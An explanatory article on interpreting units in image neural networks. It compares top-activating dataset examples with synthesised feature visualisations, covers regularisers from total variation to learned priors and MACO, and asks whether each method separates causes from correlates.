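# Explaining neurons with dataset examples and regularised visualisations: can they separate causes from correlates?

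## How do researchers explain a neuron by showing examples?

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers in it, and nobody writes down what each part is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards, and one of their oldest methods is to pick a single neuron and collect the inputs that make it respond most strongly. If nine photographs excite the same neuron and all contain a wheel, a reasonable first guess is that the neuron detects wheels. Researchers either search a collection of real inputs or have a computer construct a new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists both approaches among the main tools for describing what makes part of a network activate.

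The guess about wheels may be wrong, though. Wheels appear alongside cars and roads, and the neuron may be responding to one of those instead.

### A unit and its activation

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines an image classifier that is small by present standards and whose parts are easy to see. The classifier takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". It computes these probabilities in eight stages, called layers, each of which calculates new numbers from those it receives from the stage before.

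The first layer has 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 for each of the three colours. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights; the network replaces a negative sum with zero. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole picture. Finally, it keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves a grid of 55 by 55 numbers for each filter. This grid is a channel (Zeiler and Fergus call it a "feature map"). Later layers build channels from earlier ones in much the same way. A network made of such sliding filters is a convolutional neural network, or CNN.

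Each of the 3,025 numbers in the grid is the output of one neuron, which applies the filter at one position. Because all these neurons share the same weights, researchers often treat them as one thing. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, average over the positions and call the whole channel a unit. A unit, then, is either one neuron or one channel averaged over its positions, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. For a channel of height $H$ and width $W$ and a picture $x$, this is

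$$a(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(x)$$

where $A_{ij}(x)$ is the output of the neuron at row $i$ and column $j$.

Units at different depths respond to different features. Zeiler and Fergus found that units in the second layer of their classifier responded to corners and to edges between colours, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The classifier learned to detect features such as dog faces by training on 1.3 million labelled photographs, without anyone specifying those features.

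### Finding an input, or making one

To search a dataset, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs every picture through it and records the unit's activation each time. The researcher then sorts the pictures by activation and shows the top few, often nine. These are the unit's dataset examples, real inputs chosen because they activate the unit strongly. Zeiler and Fergus took theirs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that most later work on image units has also used. Zimmermann and colleagues searched only about half of ImageNet's training pictures, to save computing time. The sorted list also shows which pictures activate the unit moderately or not at all.

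A person still has to work out what the nine image patches have in common. Zeiler and Fergus found a unit in the fifth layer of their network whose patches seemed to share almost nothing. They also used a method that traces an activation back through the layers to the pixels behind it, and this highlighted the grass in the background. Someone with only the nine patches would probably have kept looking for a pattern in the foreground objects.

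Synthesis needs no dataset. The computer fills an image with random noise, feeds it to the network and reads off the unit's activation. Calculus then gives the gradient: for every pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. The computer nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. With $x_t$ for the image after $t$ steps and $\eta$ for the size of a step,

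$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Gradient ascent changes a picture step by step to increase a unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. Training uses the same calculus to change the weights instead of the picture. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show one run at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048, and they optimise most of their images for 2,560 steps. They usually maximise a whole channel, though the same procedure works for a single neuron at a single position. The result is called a feature visualisation, an input synthesised by optimisation to activate a unit strongly.

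Taken literally, the formula produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit but from which a person can learn almost nothing. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which is any penalty, transformation or constraint that keeps a synthesised input from becoming noise. A light form shifts the image slightly at random at every step. A heavy form uses a learned prior, a generative model of real data that keeps the search close to images that could pass for photographs.

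### Causes and correlates

Zimmermann and colleagues explain why real photographs may mislead with the example of dogs' eyes, which usually appear with dogs' faces. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 500 dog faces, all with visible eyes, and no dog's eyes anywhere else. If one unit responds only to the eyes and another only to the whole face, both will rank those 500 photographs above the other 9,500. Both sets of nine examples will therefore show dog faces, and a person will write "dog face" under each. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because the eyes and faces would still appear together. The two units behave differently only on pictures that the collection lacks, such as a lone eye or a face with the eyes painted out.

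Making such a picture is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of an input to see how the activation changes. We can use interventions to define a cause. A property of the input is a cause of a unit's activation if changing that property, with the rest held fixed, changes the activation. A correlate is a property that tends to occur with a cause but does not itself change the activation. For the eye unit, the eyes are the cause and the rest of the face is a correlate.

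This is roughly the manipulability theory of causation in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) summarises as the idea that causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects". The theory has its difficulties, but it suits neural networks unusually well. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, a researcher can alter any pixel and rerun exactly the same network as often as necessary.

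Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball and recorded the network's response at each position. When the square hid the dog's face, the activity of the most strongly responding channel in the fifth layer dropped. With the face covered and the ball in view, the classifier's answer changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball". So something in the face helped cause the channel's activity. We can't tell whether it was the eyes or the whole face, because a square that hides the face also hides the eyes.

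Sharkey and colleagues trace many of the problems with dataset examples to the fact that they involve no intervention. The examples explain a unit's activation only by correlation, so a researcher who wants to find the cause needs another method.

### The claim for synthesised images

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought it was worth synthesising images through optimisation, even though researchers can simply look through a dataset, because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

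*Feature Visualization* illustrates this with units from one layer about halfway up InceptionV1, a deeper ImageNet classifier also called GoogLeNet. For each unit, it shows dataset examples beside a synthesised image, with a question as the caption. For unit 6, the question is whether the unit detects baseballs or stripes. The photographs suggest baseballs and the synthesised image suggests stripes, presumably because a baseball's stitching looks striped. The choice is between animal faces and snouts for unit 240, clouds and fluffiness for unit 453, and buildings and sky for a fourth unit. In each case, the photographs suggest a familiar object, and the synthesised image suggests something that usually comes with it and may be enough to activate the unit.

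The optimisation starts from random noise, which contains no baseballs. If a ball's roundness doesn't affect the activation, the gradient has no component that would draw a round outline, so none should appear. Stripes do raise the activation, so the optimisation adds them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument most directly, in its discussion of curve-detecting units. Optimising an image for such a unit reliably produces curves, and the paper argues that this "establishes a causal link", since everything in the image is there because it made the unit fire more. Gradient ascent can be seen as making a few thousand small interventions and keeping those that raise the activation.

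This argument is good as long as only the unit's gradient shapes the image. In practice regularisation shapes it too, and a constraint that favours realistic pictures might well add the rest of the baseball around the stripes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that strong regularisation gives more realistic examples "at risk of misleading correlations". Their claim is therefore safest for lightly regularised images, which are also the hardest to interpret.

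Even with a perfect regulariser, a synthesised image would still show only one input near the top of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a function's extreme values do not, in general, describe the whole function. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, add that a property that produces, say, 70% of the maximum activation may never appear in the image.

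The pairs are weak evidence because the authors chose them to illustrate a point. They don't report how often photographs and synthesised images disagree, or how often the synthesised image is right when they do. They also don't report showing unit 6 a striped shirt or a ball without stitching, which would have settled that case. Borowski and colleagues raise the general concern that the attractive images in publications may not represent a network's units as a whole, and they and others ran experiments with people partly for such reasons.

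The 2017 article does not recommend using synthesised images alone, and one of its own examples shows why. A single synthesised image for unit 143, in the same layer, has eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. When the authors had the optimiser produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be fur. The photographs supported this, as one thing that excited the unit was a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. The first synthesised image had been misleading, and the real examples helped to correct it. *Zoom In* likewise recommends using synthesis to supply the causal link and dataset examples to show whether some other kind of input also excites the unit.

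### Units that respond to several things

A unit often responds to more than one kind of input. Units that respond strongly to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. The standard example is unit 55 in a later layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues found no hidden resemblance between cats and cars that would explain this. There is no single cause to find for such a unit, and nine photographs or one synthesised image may show only some of the things it responds to. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, that interpretations of polysemantic units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

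Partly for this reason, many researchers now study sparse autoencoder features instead of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained on the activations of the network being studied. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from the few that are not zero. Each entry in the list corresponds to a feature, which is a direction in the layer's activations made from a fixed mixture of many neurons. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing.

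A feature, like a neuron, has an activation for every input, so dataset search and regularised optimisation apply to it unchanged, and the same question about causes arises. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) study features of the vision model DINOv3 in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count both methods among the main existing approaches and describe a familiar trade-off. A search can return only images from a finite dataset, which may activate the feature weakly, while optimisation can produce images that activate it strongly but resemble nothing real.

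Many researchers now also want a neuron description, a short text, usually machine-written, describing what a unit or feature responds to. They still use pictures too. For example, *LINE* (2026), which presents a method for writing such descriptions with a language model, shows each unit's four most activating ImageNet photographs next to phrases like "king penguin" and "street sign".

### What a wrong label costs

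Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Suppose an auditor checking such a model finds a unit whose nine top photographs all show an angler with a catch, and labels it "fish". If fingers are the cause, an auditor relying on this label will wrongly expect a strong response to a trout in a stream, when the unit will hardly respond, and won't expect it to respond to a hand holding a telephone, when it will.

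Checking more photographs of the same sort would not expose the mistake, because fish and fingers occur together in them and either label predicts the activations about equally well. The label fails on new inputs, which are usually the reason for the audit. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. Räuker and colleagues point out that test sets typically fail to cover all the inputs a system will receive in use, so an auditor who has identified the wrong cause may learn of it only after the model is deployed.

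## How does regularisation shape a synthesised image?

To avoid the meaningless patterns of plain gradient ascent, researchers usually add a second term to the search. With $a(x)$ again for the unit's activation, the usual objective is

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for images unlike photographs, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the researcher chooses. At $\lambda = 0$ the search maximises only the unit's activation. As $\lambda$ grows, the search produces images with a lower penalty but also a lower activation, and at very large values the unit has little influence on the image.

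*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses an early version of this method to visualise the classes of an image classifier. The penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, $\|x\|_2^2$, and $a(x)$ is the logit of a class, its raw score before the classifier converts scores into probabilities. If $a(x)$ were a probability instead, the search could raise it for "goose" just by lowering the scores of all the other classes, because probabilities add up to one, and the image might contain nothing like a goose.

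### Without a penalty

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness level, out of 256, changes a unit's activation by 0.001. Moving every number one level in the direction that raises the activation would then raise it by about 150, and the picture would still look the same. The gradient gives this direction for every number, so gradient ascent finds such changes easily. This is also a standard explanation of adversarial examples, which are images altered almost imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

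An unpenalised search runs for many steps, so its patterns become visible. Most are high-frequency, meaning that brightness alternates over a pixel or two. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples and partly explains them. Many layers skip positions or keep only the largest value in a neighbourhood. When the gradient is traced back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. With enough steps, the image also shows some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the fine patterns dominate.

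These patterns excite the unit, so they are causes by the definition used here, and it isn't obvious that a researcher should remove them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, observe that the structured noise in adversarial examples is very unlikely to occur in natural images, which is the usual reason for ignoring it. Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project, objects in an essay that nobody has conclusively proved that real photographs lack such patterns, so classifiers may be using them. A regulariser makes pictures legible, but it also determines which causes they leave out.

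*Feature Visualization* arranges methods on a spectrum from no regularisation to dataset examples, with penalties on fine detail, robustness to small transformations, and learned priors in between. Dataset examples are the most strictly constrained because the image must come from the dataset.

### Penalising fine detail

The squared-pixel penalty only keeps pixel values small. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) implements it by multiplying the image by $1-\gamma$ at every step, with $\gamma = 0.001$ in one set of runs. The penalty treats each pixel separately, so it is the same for a checkerboard and a smooth shape made from the same pixel values. It therefore does little to reduce noise.

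Total variation compares each pixel with its neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who were reconstructing images from a network's activations, used

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

In a row of ten pixels with $\beta = 1$, pixels that alternate between 0 and 1 produce nine jumps and a penalty of 9. Five zeros followed by five ones produce one jump and a penalty of 1. The penalty is therefore higher for noise than for a clean outline.

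With $\beta = 1$, Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes in their reconstructions. Raising $\beta$ to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the image. At $\beta = 2$, the penalty for a sharp jump from 0 to 1 is still 1, but the penalty for the same rise in four steps of 0.25 is only $4 \times 0.0625 = 0.25$, so the regulariser favours blurred edges.

Another approach is to blur the image after every gradient step, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* uses a very slight blur, with a radius of 0.3 pixels. The strength of the regularisation depends on the settings, even though this procedure has no $\lambda$. Another set of runs in the paper used smaller gradient steps and slightly more blur. The blur doesn't shrink with the steps, so the image was far more strongly regularised.

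*Feature Visualization* points out that blurring amounts to a squared penalty on each wave in an image's Fourier transform, with a weight that depends on the wave's frequency. The transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones a couple of pixels wide. Blurring weakens sharp edges along with the noise because both depend on fine waves. A bilateral filter, which averages only neighbours of similar brightness, preserves edges somewhat better. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) proposes replacing the usual Gaussian blur with a Sobolev filter, which gives crisper details.

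The bias in all these methods is fairly easy to predict. A unit that responds to fine mesh may look as if it responds to something coarser. But a smoothness penalty contains no information about dogs or wheels, so it can't add either to the image. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) describes total variation as a weak but relatively unbiased prior.

### Shifting, rotating and scaling

Transformation robustness changes what the search maximises:

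$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a(\tau(x))\right]$$

At each step the computer applies a randomly chosen transformation $\tau$ to the image before measuring the activation, so the image has to excite the unit on average over many slightly different versions. This suppresses anything that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. For example, shifting a checkerboard with one-pixel squares by one pixel swaps black and white, so a pattern that excites the unit in one position may do the opposite in the next, and the gains cancel over many random shifts. A dog's eye thirty pixels across hardly changes when it moves by one pixel.

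The code for *Feature Visualization* makes modest changes to the image, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. *SALVE* (2025) still uses simple methods like these, combining a squared-pixel penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise sparse autoencoder features.

### Learned priors

A learned prior replaces these rules of thumb with a network trained on real images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a network $G$ that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its training had three goals. The picture had to match the real photograph from which the code came, it had to produce similar activations in a classifier, and another network had to be unable to tell it from a photograph.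 The researchers then froze the generator and searched over codes $y$ instead of pixels:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|$$

The regularisation weight $\lambda$ is only 0.005, but the search is still tightly constrained because it can reach only images that the generator $G$ can produce. $G$ has learned to produce images that resemble photographs, so the noise disappears and many of the results look almost real.

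Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, write the prior as a separate force on the image. They train a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a noisy image $x$ and returns a cleaner one, $R_x(x)$. The difference $R_x(x) - x$ points from the present image towards more typical ones. For a class $c$, each step is then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\,(R_x(x_t) - x_t) + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log p(c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \text{noise}$$

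The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the image more typical, the $\epsilon_2$ term makes the classifier more confident of class $c$, and the noise keeps the results varied. In effect, the search samples from the distribution of real images, with more weight on those that excite the unit. Setting $\epsilon_1$ and the noise to zero recovers the unregularised search. The squared-pixel penalty also fits the formula, because it amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve. Every regulariser of this kind can be read as an assumption about which images are probable, and a learned prior is a far more detailed assumption. The autoencoder modelled images poorly when applied directly to pixels, and the best pictures came from a version that combined the autoencoder idea with a generator.

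According to *Feature Visualization*, a search with a strong enough prior starts to resemble a search over the dataset. In an example from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, the earlier generator method was applied to the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, and kept producing close-ups of one plant against a green background, even from different random starts. These images closely resembled the nine training photographs that most activated the unit. *Deep Image Prior* reports a related weakness when images are reconstructed from activations with a learned prior, as the results tend to drift towards an average image.

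### Separating the prior from the unit

If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, we can't tell whether the grass matters. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that we can be more confident it does if the image they synthesise for the lawn mower unit contains grass.

But a generator trained on photographs may have added the grass, just as a constraint that favours realistic images might add a baseball around the stripes. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that with learned priors "it may be unclear what came from the model being visualized". *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) goes further and calls it impossible to separate the model's contribution from the prior's.

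Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator, which had been trained on ordinary pictures, would make every unit's visualisation look like a normal photograph. They trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 1,000 of altered copies. They cut the copies into quarters and shuffled them for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the copies for the third. The visualisations for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details, so the generator had not simply made every image look normal.

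This is good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, but it doesn't show whether the grass in a lawn mower image comes from the unit or the generator. A classifier has to use the blur to tell a blurred goldfish from an ordinary one, so the unit's gradient pushes the image away from sharpness. A lawn mower unit that ignores grass has no gradient against it, so the generator could still add grass.

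Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, describes regularisation as a "pre-interpretation" of the network, before anyone looks at the picture. In one of Offert's examples, Gabriel Goh used the generator method on a Yahoo classifier for pornographic images. The least pornographic images Goh could synthesise were pastoral scenes of hills and streams. Goh thought such landscapes had probably served as negative examples in training. That is plausible, but the generator may also have contributed some of the scenery, and Yahoo had not released the training data that might have settled this.

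### Optimising waves instead of pixels

The authors of *Feature Visualization* avoided learned priors for most of their own images. Besides random transformations, they relied on a change of variables. Instead of adjusting pixels, the computer adjusts the waves that make up the image:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds a number for each wave, $w$ multiplies it by a fixed weight that is larger for broad waves, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into a picture. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, while the waves vary roughly independently, so researchers call the waves a decorrelated basis. The method also removes the correlation between red, green and blue, as measured in the training set.

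Strictly speaking, this isn't regularisation. Every picture still corresponds to some $z$, and none of them pays a penalty. To see what does change, write the transformation as a matrix, $x = Bz$. A gradient step on $z$ changes the picture by

$$\Delta x = \eta\, B B^{\top} \nabla_x a(x)$$

Since $B$ is invertible, this is zero exactly where the ordinary gradient is zero, so the route of the search changes but the peaks of the activation don't move. If a broad wave has weight 1 and a fine wave has weight 0.01, the same gradient moves the broad wave 10,000 times as far in one step. Mathematicians call this rescaling preconditioning. Blurring the image itself does change where the search ends, because the blur keeps removing detail that the gradient has added.

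If the activation had a single peak, preconditioning would only save time. A deep network's activation has many peaks, so preconditioning may also change which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether its preconditioner also regularises. Ordinary gradient ascent was still improving after exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was merely slow. But with all other regularisers switched off, the preconditioner did seem to reduce fine patterns. Since researchers stop after a limited number of steps, a pattern that grows very slowly is effectively excluded, so in practice preconditioning probably acts as a mild prior.

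### Fixing the amount of detail

Fel and colleagues found that slowing changes to the fine, high-frequency waves was not enough for newer networks. They used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to synthesise images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, these images contained much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, an excess they had not seen with older networks.

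Their method, magnitude constrained optimisation or MACO, fixes the amount of each wave in advance. A wave has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. MACO averages the magnitudes over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and keeps them constant. Only the phases remain free:

$$\varphi^\star = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a\!\left(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\right)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{photographs}}\left[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\right]$$

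At each of 256 steps, the computer builds an image from the fixed magnitudes and the current phases. It adds a little random noise, takes a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average, enlarges the crop and measures the activation. It then adjusts the phases to raise the activation. There is no $\lambda$ to choose. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

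The magnitudes are the same for every unit and contain no objects, so MACO can't add grass to a picture of a lawn mower as a generator might. But each wave keeps its natural strength whether or not the unit responds to it, so the image for a unit that responds only to stripes of one width will contain every other width as well. MACO therefore includes a transparency map, which averages the gradients over the whole search and fades out the areas where they were small.

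Fel and colleagues compared methods on 500 synthesised images per network, each for one output class. Their plausibility score uses activations in a network's intermediate layers to measure how far an image is from real pictures of its class. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses another classifier's activations to compare the whole set of synthesised images with a set of photographs. For both, lower scores mean the images are closer to real ones. A transferability score gives the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, MACO beat the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization* on all three measures. For example, the classifier ConvNeXt assigned 96% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 52% of the Fourier method's.

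These scores mostly measure resemblance to real pictures of the class. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of the comparison because these would inevitably improve the measured distance to natural images. A good score therefore doesn't show that an image contains the causes of the activation. The researchers ran a separate experiment with people to test whether the images were useful.

They also removed parts of each method in turn and measured the class's logit on FlexiViT:

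| Version | Logit | FID | Plausibility distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 | 571.7 |
| No transparency map | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| No transparency map or crops | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| No transparency map, crops or noise | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |
| Complete Fourier method | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the logit, from about 5 to 11.7, while the FID rose from about 208 to 324.5. The logit rose even more with the Fourier method. Fel and colleagues conclude that images close to natural ones do not necessarily maximise the logit. So a picture captioned as the input that a unit responds to most is only the best input that the regulariser allows, and here it reaches less than half of the logit achieved without the crops and noise. The experiment doesn't show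 whether the difference comes from adversarial noise or partly from properties that the network also uses in photographs.

### Newer methods

Recent methods mostly use more information from real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthesised image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For an output class, the references are random photographs of that class. For an internal unit, they are the image patches that excite it most.

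VITAL compares two distributions by sorting the values in each and pairing those of equal rank. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 9 and 4 on the synthesised image and 2, 5 and 3 on a reference. The method pairs 1 with 2, 4 with 3 and 9 with 5. The loss is the mean squared difference, $(1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6$, and gradient steps change the image to reduce it. An image that repeats the same eye forty times has far too many high values in some channels, so the method discourages repetition.

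The references may contain correlates. Görgün and colleagues give the example of grass, which may activate channels in many bird photographs but is irrelevant to a unit that detects beaks. For internal units, they therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which they compute by tracing the unit's activation back through the layers and dividing it among the earlier neurons. The grass should then receive little weight if the relevance scores are right.

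VITAL's images are much more realistic than MACO's. On the classifier ResNet50, their FID is about 59, against 361 for MACO, and participants in user studies also preferred them. But we can no longer argue that everything in the image is there because it made the unit fire more. Things appear in a VITAL image because they help it match the reference photographs, so the method is close to explaining a unit with dataset examples.

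*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the words of a prompt for an image generator. A language model, BERT, fills in the blanks of a phrase such as "a picture of a ...", and Stable Diffusion draws the result. The gradient of the classifier's activation on that picture runs back through Stable Diffusion and is used to adjust a set of numbers that influence BERT's choice of words. Another language model then captions the pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to use. This prior is very strong because the search can produce only what Stable Diffusion draws for a short phrase. Zhou and colleagues object that going through a prompt loses information, especially for units inside the network.

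DEXTER's comparison indicates roughly how much the prior contributes. Over 30 classes, the classifier recognised 64.7% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the class name alone, with no optimisation, and 75.4% of DEXTER's. For the 15 classes whose labelled features belong to the object, the score rose only from 86.4% to 87.9%. For the 15 with spurious features, which accompany the object but are not part of it, the score rose from 43.1% to 63.0%. The optimisation therefore seems to capture something about the classifier, mainly where the classifier relies on context, but much of each picture would have appeared without it.

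Carnemolla and colleagues tried to rule out bias from the other networks by starting the search with a wrong word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score was 76.8%, slightly better than without the wrong word. This shows that the starting word hardly matters, but the test can't show whether Stable Diffusion adds its own usual backgrounds, because both conditions used it.

They also added visual cues from the written reports to the plain prompts. Average recognition rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, though for "rifle" it fell from 85% to 68% after they added people in dark clothing. Some of the gains are hard to interpret. Recognition of "a puck" rose from 0% to 79% once the prompt mentioned ice hockey, but this may only be because Stable Diffusion had not been drawing hockey pucks before.

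Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, turn the method on an image generator itself. Their latent visualisation by optimisation looks for inputs that excite sparse autoencoder features, or single channels, inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. This model makes an image by removing noise from it in many steps, and it works on a compressed version of the image, the latent $z$. The researchers find the steps at which a feature is most active, add the amount of noise that the model expects there, and adjust the latent by gradient ascent. They combine most of the classical regularisers with two new penalties:

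$$R_{\text{range}} = \text{mean}\left(\max(0, |z|-3)^2\right), \qquad R_{\text{moment}} = |\text{mean}(z)| + \left|\sqrt{\text{var}(z)}-1\right|$$

These keep the latent's values within the range that the model can turn back into a normal picture.

Even so, a search that started from random noise ended in noise for every channel and feature they tested. They had to start from an image that the model generated while they artificially amplified the feature. This starting image is also a prior, and a slightly awkward one. They explain that amplifying a feature reveals its effects on the output, not what activates it, so the starting image may add some of those effects to a picture that is supposed to show causes.

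They did catch one error of this sort. While choosing how strongly to amplify, they saw a house-like shape in the starting image for one channel. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels when they used the same random seed, so it came from the seed, not the channel. Comparing unrelated units under the same seed is easy and would be useful for the other methods too.

### Tuning until the pictures look good

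The computer adjusts the pixels using penalties, a step size and a number of steps that a researcher has tuned, usually by looking at the results. For their generator method, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried random settings and kept those that gave "the highest quality images". They also found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was, so selecting for recognisable pictures did not select for pictures that excite the unit.

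Szokalski and Modrzejewski also say openly that they changed a setting only when the new pictures were "visually superior". Because the added noise helped some features and harmed others, they ran each feature with and without it and reported the better result. They point out that the field has no accepted measure of interpretability, so it is hard to see what other criterion they could have used.

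The image synthesised for one of their features looked like a muddy crowd under weak regularisation and like cables under stronger transformations. They think the stronger setting helped the search escape from an uninterpretable peak, and the feature's dataset examples do contain cable-like structures. They may well be right. But if a researcher picks a setting because it makes the image resemble the dataset examples, the resemblance is no longer independent evidence about the unit.

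The essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems compares this with a scientist who tries one statistical analysis after another until a result looks significant. This is fine for exploration, but it can't confirm that a network's units detect things people would recognise, because the researchers chose the method to produce recognisable pictures. They could partly remedy this by choosing the settings using some units, then keeping them fixed and publishing the pictures for all the others, including the ugly ones.

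A preference for natural-looking pictures may also hide the features an auditor most needs to find. Fel and colleagues concede that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal spurious features, and that it might then score worse on their metrics. If a classifier recognised horses by the small print in a photographer's watermark, the input that most activates its horse unit might be a page covered in tiny lettering, with far more fine detail than any photograph. MACO could not produce that page because it fixes the amount of fine detail beforehand, and a researcher choosing settings by eye would probably mistake it for noise.

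## Why does a stronger prior let correlates in?

If a synthesised lawn mower stands on grass, the generator may have added the grass only because lawn mowers usually stand on it. We can calculate how often this should happen using a framework that Zhou and colleagues built for another purpose. They treat the explanation of a unit as a distribution of images instead of a single image, and they compare methods by the distribution each one samples from.

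### Cutting off the distribution or tilting it

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image $x$ among natural images, and let $s(x)$ be the unit's activation on it. An explanation is a new distribution, $q$. Its images should activate the unit strongly, and they should also resemble natural images. Zhou and colleagues measure the resemblance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\bigl(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\bigr)$$

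which is zero when $q$ and $p$ are the same and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$.

Dataset search amounts to a strict demand that every image exceed some activation threshold $m$. The closest distribution to $p$ that meets this demand is $p$ itself with everything below the threshold cut off:

$$q_m(x) = \frac{p(x)}{P(s > m)} \;\text{ if } s(x) > m, \qquad q_m(x) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

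Zhou and colleagues prefer a soft constraint, under which only the average activation has to reach a target. The closest distribution is then

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ takes whatever value gives the target average. Every image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. With $\beta = 1$, for example, an image with activation 5 gains a factor of about 7.4 over an image with activation 3.

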